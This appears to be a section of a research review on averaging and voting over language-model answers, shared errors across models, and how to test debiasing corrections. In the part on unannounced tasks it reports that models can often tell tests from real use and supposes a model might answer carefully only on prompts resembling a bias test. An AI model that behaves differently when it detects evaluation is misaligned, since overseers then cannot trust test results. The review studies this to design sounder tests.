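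One person can also make both guesses. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler studied this "crowd within" in 2008 and found that averaging one person's guesses reduces error, though less than averaging guesses from different people. A person who guesses again mostly draws on the same knowledge, so her random error changes but her systematic error stays about the same.

Herzog and Hertwig tried to make people's second guesses differ more from their first. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, and then to date them again. About half just made a second estimate. The others assumed their first estimate was wrong, thought of reasons why, and used those reasons to make a new one. This procedure, which the researchers call dialectical bootstrapping, adapts consider-the-opposite but keeps the first answer and averages it with the second.

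| Second estimate | Gain in accuracy from averaging, in percentage points | Pairs that bracketed the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, simply repeated | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| Same person, dialectical | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1 | 17.6% |

If the second guess falls on the other side of the truth from the first, averaging the two improves accuracy even when the second is almost three times as far off. But about a quarter of the students who used the dialectical procedure became less accurate.

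Critics dispute whether the dialectical instructions helped. People who simply guess again often repeat their first answer. Herzog and Hertwig took each student's median gain over the 40 questions, so anyone who repeated most answers scored zero, however much the changed answers helped. The critics say the advantage of the instructions disappears with measures that don't depend on how often people repeat their answers. Both sides accept that averaging one person's guesses can help, and Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cite eight papers on the subject going back to 1932. There is weaker evidence that arguing with yourself makes the second guess more useful.

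### Thirty answers from one model

A model's repeated answers to the same prompt scatter around its average answer to that prompt. In the marketing-budget example, twenty runs with the high anchor averaged 52%. Two hundred runs would estimate the anchored average more precisely, but wouldn't bring it closer to the unanchored 40%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much repeated sampling helps on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Fifteen open models answered 529 of them in groups of up to 30 copies. The true answers ranged over many powers of ten, so the researchers measured errors and took averages on a logarithmic scale.

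Averaging 30 answers reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer, and by 5.4% for the model that improved most. If the answers had been just as spread out but unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced error by 74% to 79%.

The copies' answers to any one question were close to independent once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the model's average error on it. In the formula, that average error is *b* for the question. Over many questions, though, it is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so it shows up as a correlation between copies, with a median of 0.906. A crowd of *n* answers with correlation ρ is worth this many independent ones:

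effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 30 answers and a correlation of 0.906, that is about 1.1.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at about two million. People's judgments of size show a similar pull toward the middle. But this pattern explained only about 17% of the error that a model's answers shared, and the rest varied across questions with no simple pattern.

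These were small and medium-sized models with their reasoning modes off, so newer reasoning models might behave differently. Averaging works better when a model's answers vary more. Averaging reduced gpt-oss-20b's error by 21.7% on 15 questions about the number of objects in a container.

### What a majority vote can fix

When answers are categories or exact results, they can be combined by voting instead of averaging. Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known voting method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled several chains of thought, and took the most common final answer. This improved on a single chain in all four models they tested.

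Voting works when the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to the virus problem, 2%, in 60% of samples and the tempting answer, 95%, in the other 40%. A vote over 25 samples will be right about 85% of the time. Voting corrects occasional slips, such as a mistake in multiplication or a forgotten base rate, because the correct answers outnumber them.

If the proportions are reversed, a single sample is right 40% of the time, but the same vote is right only about 15% of the time, so voting makes the model wrong more often. A user who sees 15 of 25 samples agree may also take this as evidence for the shared answer and trust it more than they should.

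### Different models often make the same mistake

Using several models instead of one would help more if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

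Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of the three wrong options attracts 70% of all errors and the others 15% each, two models that err independently will still choose the same wrong option in 54% of the cases where both are wrong. A tempting option can win a majority vote whether or not the models err independently.

Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on errors when they came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were individually more accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with accuracy in 130 models, even though they compared each model only with similarly accurate ones from other developers. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, because two models that are each 90% accurate will both be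 right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated.

Newer studies show how much shared errors can weaken a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images and estimated that they were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters.

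Adding more models can't eliminate the errors they share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate that a majority vote approaches as the number of models grows. If each model is 80% accurate and the models' underlying tendencies to err have a correlation of 0.5, that rate is about 12%, compared with 20% for one model alone.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or about 5%, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 95%. A set of multiple-choice science questions produced no such shared failures. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for free answers, every model failed on the same ten. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess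 right, so multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all the models share.

### Crowds of forecasters

Forecasting is a natural use for averaging because nobody knows the answer yet. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between this median and the forecasts of 925 people. But with only 31 questions, the test could have missed a substantial difference.

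In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested 15 later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The main comparison used 94 questions settled after all the models' training data ended, so no model could have learned the outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better.

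| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of 15 models | 0.343 |
| Mean of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network trained to combine the models | 0.264 |
| 50% for every question | 0.250 |
| Weighted formula fitted to past questions | 0.241 |

The 50% row isn't Douven's, but it follows from the definition, since 0.5² is 0.25. Averaging 15 models did worse than always answering 50%, because the models were too sure of their answers and averaging doesn't remove overconfidence that they share. Most of the weighted formula's improvement over the plain mean came just from doing slightly better than always answering 50%. The formula still picked up some information, because it gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one in about 63% of pairs, while the plain mean did no better than chance.

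The formula gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the final forecast. This can make sense when models share a bias. If one of them has little useful knowledge, subtracting part of its answer removes some of the bias from the total. Models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights, positive or negative, while accuracy had little effect on the size of the weights.

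Douven also compared models with the market's price at the time each model's training data ended. On the larger original set of 208 questions, the models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's. The models could not search for news, so a system that can search may do better.

### Which differences help

Making a model's answers more varied isn't enough to cancel their bias. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models. The spread of answers more than quadrupled, but the error of a group of ten answers changed by about 1% at most, because the answers were scattered more widely around nearly the same wrong average.

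Using different prompts has had mixed results. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a group its own template for splitting up the problem, the group's error fell by 4.6%, though this could be due to chance because they tested many changes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving voters different strategies for competition mathematics, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, didn't work.

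Averaging answers from opposing starting points is more promising when the starting point itself causes the bias. In the marketing-budget example, the average answers were 52% after the high anchor and 31% after the low one. Their mean, 41.5%, is close to the unanchored answer because the anchors pulled in opposite directions. Swapping the order of two options uses the same idea. But anchors of 80% and 60% would both pull the answer up, so the user has to choose numbers on either side of a reasonable answer. Even then, like consistency training, averaging only brings back the model's unanchored answer, which may be wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried different starting points in a mixed group and saw no clear gain, but each starting point always went to the same model, so the result is weak evidence about the method.

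Combining model families lowers the correlation more reliably. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, single answers from different models correlated at 0.59, and answers from the same model at 0.91. Five models of similar accuracy together had 6.6% less error than groups of copies of each one, but they didn't reliably beat copies of the best of the five. Chen found a correlation of 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy and 0.80 between samples of one model. A vote of three different models was right 2.7 percentage points more often, on average, than a vote of three samples from the best model.

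That advantage depends on the models being about equally good. Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models of varying quality. On a hard test, the majority vote scored an average of ten points lower than the trio's best member. Two weak models that make the same mistake will outvote a strong one.

Discussion between copies of a model can make their answers more alike without removing the error they share. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let groups of five copies see each other's answers and revise them, the spread fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. Copies that revised their answers alone improved at least as much. Discussion seems to help people more. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) cites several studies in which averaging the agreed estimates of small groups was more accurate than averaging many independent estimates. People in a group may have different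 knowledge to share, but copies of one model with the same prompt have little new information to exchange.

Adding people to a crowd of models should help when their errors differ from the models'. For example, the seven models that showed a reversed framing effect might partly offset people who show the usual one. But in Douven's comparison, the market was much more accurate than the models, so weighting the two equally could produce a worse forecast than the market's alone. Anchoring affects people and models in the same direction, so people who read the same anchored prompt would add to the shared error. To reduce it, the user would have to ask people who haven't seen the anchoring number.

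## How should a correction be tested?

Any remedy for bias can seem to work when it doesn't. A warning may lower every answer without correcting the bias, and a retrained model may only have learned what the test looks like. Psychologists have spent decades finding such mistakes in their own studies, and their precautions suggest how to test remedies in models. The researcher first measures the bias, then compares the remedy with no treatment and with a placebo. The next tests use new items, other formats and other biases. Finally, the researcher tries the remedy on a realistic task that isn't presented as a test, and tests it again after further training or in a long conversation.

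### Baseline

If a researcher doesn't score the model before applying a remedy, she can credit the remedy with removing a bias the model never had. She can also conclude that the remedy is harmless because her test could not detect harm.

Benchmarks can miss the damage a correction does. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues used 25 benchmarks to check whether activation steering harmed two models' other abilities. Before steering, Llama got 0.5% of the answers right on one benchmark with two options per question, where guessing would get half right. Both models scored 0% on another, so steering couldn't lower their scores there. Qwen started at 1.5% on a third and gained an average of 21 points under steering, which partly hid its losses on other benchmarks. Huang and colleagues suspect faults in the prompts or scoring and advise caution about these benchmarks.

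### Untreated and placebo controls

Scores can change without any treatment. People get better at a test by taking it again, which is why the lack of an untrained group weakens Morewedge and colleagues' results. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn from practice, but its developer may change the service between tests. Treated and untreated prompts should therefore run over the same period, in random order. Jhang collected one configuration's answers in two separate periods and doesn't treat differences between the periods as evidence that the model changed.

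A placebo controls for the effect of intervening at all. In medicine it is a pill without the drug, and for a prompt it is a passage of similar length and tone that doesn't mention the bias. If the warning is "The number in this question is arbitrary, so ignore it when you make your estimate," the placebo could be "The report for this company is short, so write plainly when you give your estimate."

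In the marketing-budget example, the average answers under the high and low anchors were 21 points apart. Suppose the placebo reduces the gap to 17 points and the warning reduces it to 14. Of the 7-point reduction with the warning, 4 points come from adding any sentence and only 3 from the warning's content.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports such a comparison, in which two models acting as judges saw a real explanation, a placebo explanation or none. GPT-4o's accuracy was 36.7% with no explanation, 43.3% with a real one and 40.0% with the placebo, so the apparent gain with the placebo was half that with a real explanation. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with either kind of explanation than with none. None of these differences was statistically reliable, but a researcher who saw only GPT-4o's results without the placebo might have concluded that explanations help.

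Irrelevant text sometimes changes a model's judgments, so a placebo can't replace the untreated control. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), models judged pairs of answers that came from the same language model but carried labels naming different kinds of system. On a measure where 0 means no effect, the labels shifted verdicts toward the favored answer by 0.42 to 0.49 for three of the five judges. If a placebo increases bias in this way, a correction that does nothing will seem to reduce bias when compared with it.

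Controls can also show which part of a remedy matters. Jhang asked models for five estimates, with or without a weight for how likely each one was to be right. Asking for weights raised the average error on problems that require Bayes' rule by 2.75 percentage points. Averaging those same weighted estimates equally changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The error therefore rose because the models were asked for weights, not because the weights were used in the average. Comparing only the two ways of averaging would have missed this.

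### New items

A psychologist can ask volunteers whether they have seen a puzzle before. A model's pretraining data may include the puzzle and its answer, a problem called contamination. Contamination can hide a bias, because a model that recalls the answer can get the puzzle right even if its reasoning is biased. It can also make a remedy look effective if the added instruction only makes the model more likely to recall the answer.

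Hindsight bias is especially hard to test with public items, because the comparison needs a reasoner who doesn't know the outcome. Jhang took everyday situations and their possible outcomes from a public dataset, so the models might have seen them in training. Jhang therefore doesn't claim that the hindsight results are unaffected by memorization.

The researcher should change the numbers in a familiar test problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. If only the names and places change, a model can still get the problem right from memory. The researcher should also keep some items unpublished for testing later models.

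### Untaught formats and biases

A correction that works in one prompt format may not work in others. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) corrected the tendency of 12 open models to favor particular answers, such as "yes" or the first option. Their method removed most of this preference and improved performance. But a correction calculated from the models' probabilities depended heavily on the model, the dataset and the prompt format. A correction fitted to yes-or-no questions might therefore fail on multiple-choice ones, or add a new preference.

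Testing a remedy on biases it wasn't trained to correct shows how broadly it works. Chua and colleagues' training, for example, reduced the influence of several unfamiliar hints but not order bias. Transfer to other biases is weak evidence for a remedy unless it also outperforms a placebo, such as a random steering direction. When Huang and colleagues used a steering direction learned from one family of biases on another, bias scores fell by 0.13 on average, almost as much as the 0.14 within the same family, but random directions worked about as well.

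### A task that doesn't announce itself

People in experiments try to work out the experiment's purpose. In 1962, the psychologist Martin Orne described volunteers who added up numbers on sheet after sheet, often for hours, and tore up each sheet when they finished it. Many thought it was a test of endurance. Orne called the clues that people use to guess a study's purpose "demand characteristics". In a debiasing study, someone who guesses that the researcher expects overconfidence can simply report lower confidence.

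When people know they are being tested, a researcher may mistake their good behavior during the test for a lasting change. For this reason, Sellier and colleagues hid their test in an ordinary class, and Korteling and colleagues counted transfer only when people didn't know anyone was measuring them.

Models can often recognize tests too. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and others asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily answer it differently, but fine-tuning could teach a model to answer carefully whenever a prompt resembles a bias test, even if the model has no wish to please the researcher.

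Many bias tests are easy for a model to recognize. In the management scenarios that Huang and colleagues borrowed from Malberg and colleagues, the model chooses among eleven options from 0% to 100%, a format few real managers would use. A more realistic test would give the model a ten-page budget report with last year's figures, an arbitrary number on page six, and a request for a draft plan. The researcher could also show each prompt to a separate copy of the model and ask whether it looks like a test. If the correction works only on prompts the copy identifies as tests, it probably won't work in ordinary use.

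### Later tests

A test right after training can overstate or understate the lasting effect. The effect may fade, but an advantage can also appear late, as in an experiment that Korteling and colleagues describe. People who played a training game twice did no better right afterward than people who played it once, and the benefit of the second session appeared only after 12 weeks.

For a model, the equivalent of those 12 weeks is further fine-tuning. This can weaken the effects of earlier training, as it did in Gautam and colleagues' calmer model, so the developer should repeat the whole test after each update.

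A correction in the prompt should be tested in long conversations, because a warning may work when the question follows immediately but fail after thirty messages about something else. The user's messages can also introduce bias. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) compares models' answers to the same scenario after a neutral message and after one that expresses a bias. Biased messages may also be longer or more emotional, so the analysis matches biased and neutral messages on features like these. A warning should be tested in a similar way, by comparing equally long conversations with and without it.

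### Testing in both directions

Even a correction that passes all these steps may have replaced one error with its opposite. Suppose a researcher trains a model to give base rates more weight. She then tests it on 100 problems where the base rate should decide the answer and 100 where strong evidence about the particular case should.

| | Right when the base rate should decide | Right when the case evidence should decide | Average |
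|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 95% | 77.5% |
| After | 90% | 70% | 80.0% |

If she had used only the first set, she would have reported a gain of 30 points. The balanced test shows a gain of 2.5 points, or five more right answers out of 200, which could easily be due to chance.

Signal detection theory explains what happened by distinguishing a shift in threshold from an improvement in discrimination. Turning up a smoke alarm's sensitivity shifts its threshold, so it catches more fires but also goes off more often for burnt toast. A sensor with better discrimination catches more fires without more false alarms.

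In the example, a hit is using the base rate when it should decide, and a false alarm is using it when the case evidence should decide. If all the model's errors on the second set are false alarms, hits rose from 60% to 90% and false alarms rose from 5% to 30%. The standard measure is:

discrimination = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0. Discrimination was 0.25 − (−1.65), or about 1.9, before training and 1.28 − (−0.52), or about 1.8, afterward. The model got no better at telling the two kinds of problem apart, and the training mostly lowered its threshold for using the base rate. On the same assumptions, the original model with a threshold halfway between the two kinds of problem would have got about 83% of each right, which is better than the trained model's average.

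A shifted threshold can still be useful. If the base rate should decide nine in ten of a user's problems, the training raises overall accuracy from 63.5% to 88%. If the base rate should decide only one in ten, the training lowers accuracy from 91.5% to 72%. The training helps when such problems make up more than about 45% of the total, so the user needs to know how common they are among her own problems.

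Some published tests can't detect this kind of overcorrection. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) gives examples in which the wrong answer has a misleadingly attractive feature and the right answer doesn't. In one, the wrong answer cites a 2021 paper for the claim that phones die if you charge them past 100%. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would get all such pairs right. A fair test also needs pairs in which the right answer has the citation.

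Scoring can hide overcorrection too. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, described two animal communities with the same proportion of good behavior, one in 26 statements and the other in 13. The model then chose a teammate from one of them. Mai and colleagues counted a preference for the larger community as an illusion but a preference for the smaller one as no illusion. Under that rule, a correction that made a model choose the smaller community every time would be a complete success. (It is also debatable whether preferring the larger community is an error, since more statements make for a more reliable record.)

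Jhang's anchoring test avoids the problem by presenting the same numbers as either random or reliable, and calculating:

selectivity = pull of the reliable number − pull of the random number

Suppose a warning reduces the pull of a relevant number from 0.50 to 0.20 and the pull of a random number from 0.30 to 0. The random number no longer has any effect, but selectivity, the difference between the two pulls, is still 0.20. The model has become less responsive to both numbers without getting better at telling which one to use. Selectivity works best as a measure on questions the model can't answer from memory.

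### Wordings and repeated runs

A test that uses only one wording of a warning can't show whether such warnings work in general. A different wording might have worked where that one failed, or a success may be due to one unusual word. The researcher should write several versions of the remedy, the placebo and each question, and report how much the results vary between them.

Anyone testing a correction also has to decide what counts as a separate observation. Mai and colleagues compared 100 people with 100 samples from each model. The people had different knowledge and habits, but each model's samples all came from the same weights. A hundred samples accurately measure how one model answers one task, but they are weak evidence of how it would answer a different task or how another model would answer the same one.

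Suppose a researcher asks a model 20 questions 50 times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.8. Using the formula for correlated answers in the previous section, each set of 50 answers is equivalent to only 50 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent answers. The 1,000 answers are then equivalent to about 25 independent ones, and the true margin of error is about six times what a calculation treating all 1,000 as independent would give.

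To handle repeated runs of the same question, researchers usually either average the runs for each question and analyze the averages, or use a method that accounts for runs being grouped by question. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* takes the second approach, grouping answers to the same scenario. A claim about models in general also requires testing many models, and related models from one developer shouldn't count as fully independent.

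More runs also make tiny effects statistically significant, so the researcher should decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter. Jhang published these minimum sizes, along with 45 planned tests, before collecting the main data. Eleven of the tests confirmed an effect in one direction, but only one effect exceeded its minimum size, and it was an increase in error.

### The plan applied to two studies

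The table shows how the plan applies to Huang and colleagues' activation steering and to *Debias It Yourself*, in which Raj and colleagues taught models five practices people use against prejudice.

| Step | Steering | Five practices |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Yes, but some tests of side effects started near zero | Yes |
| Untreated and placebo controls | Both, with random directions as the placebo | Untreated models and 11 rival methods, but no neutral request to revise in the main comparison |
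| New items | Partly: questions held out from a public set | Partly: not used in the fine-tuning, but from public benchmarks of 2018 to 2022 |
| Untaught formats | No: one benchmark for each family of biases | Yes: sentence choices, multiple choice, pronouns and open-ended text |
| Untaught biases | Yes | Partly: from gender to other social categories |
| Realistic, unannounced task | No | No dialogue or agent tasks |
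| Repeat after further training or in a long conversation | No | No long conversation |
| Both directions | Partly: on social questions, refusing to choose always counts as unbiased | Mostly: a preference in either direction counts as bias, and separate tests check reasoning |

The steering study includes the more informative control, but steering didn't clearly pass it. Its debiasing prompts had no placebo. A similar control would have been easy to add, since the researchers matched the lengths of two opposing instructions about order bias in another part of the study, at 43 tokens each for Llama.

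Raj and colleagues' results hold up over a wider range of tests, but it is less clear why the method works. Most of the improvement came from guided revision, and a second attempt might reduce bias regardless of the instructions. The most useful next experiment would compare their revision instructions with equally long ones that ask only for clearer writing. If both reduced bias equally, the benefit would come from revising alone rather than from the five human practices.
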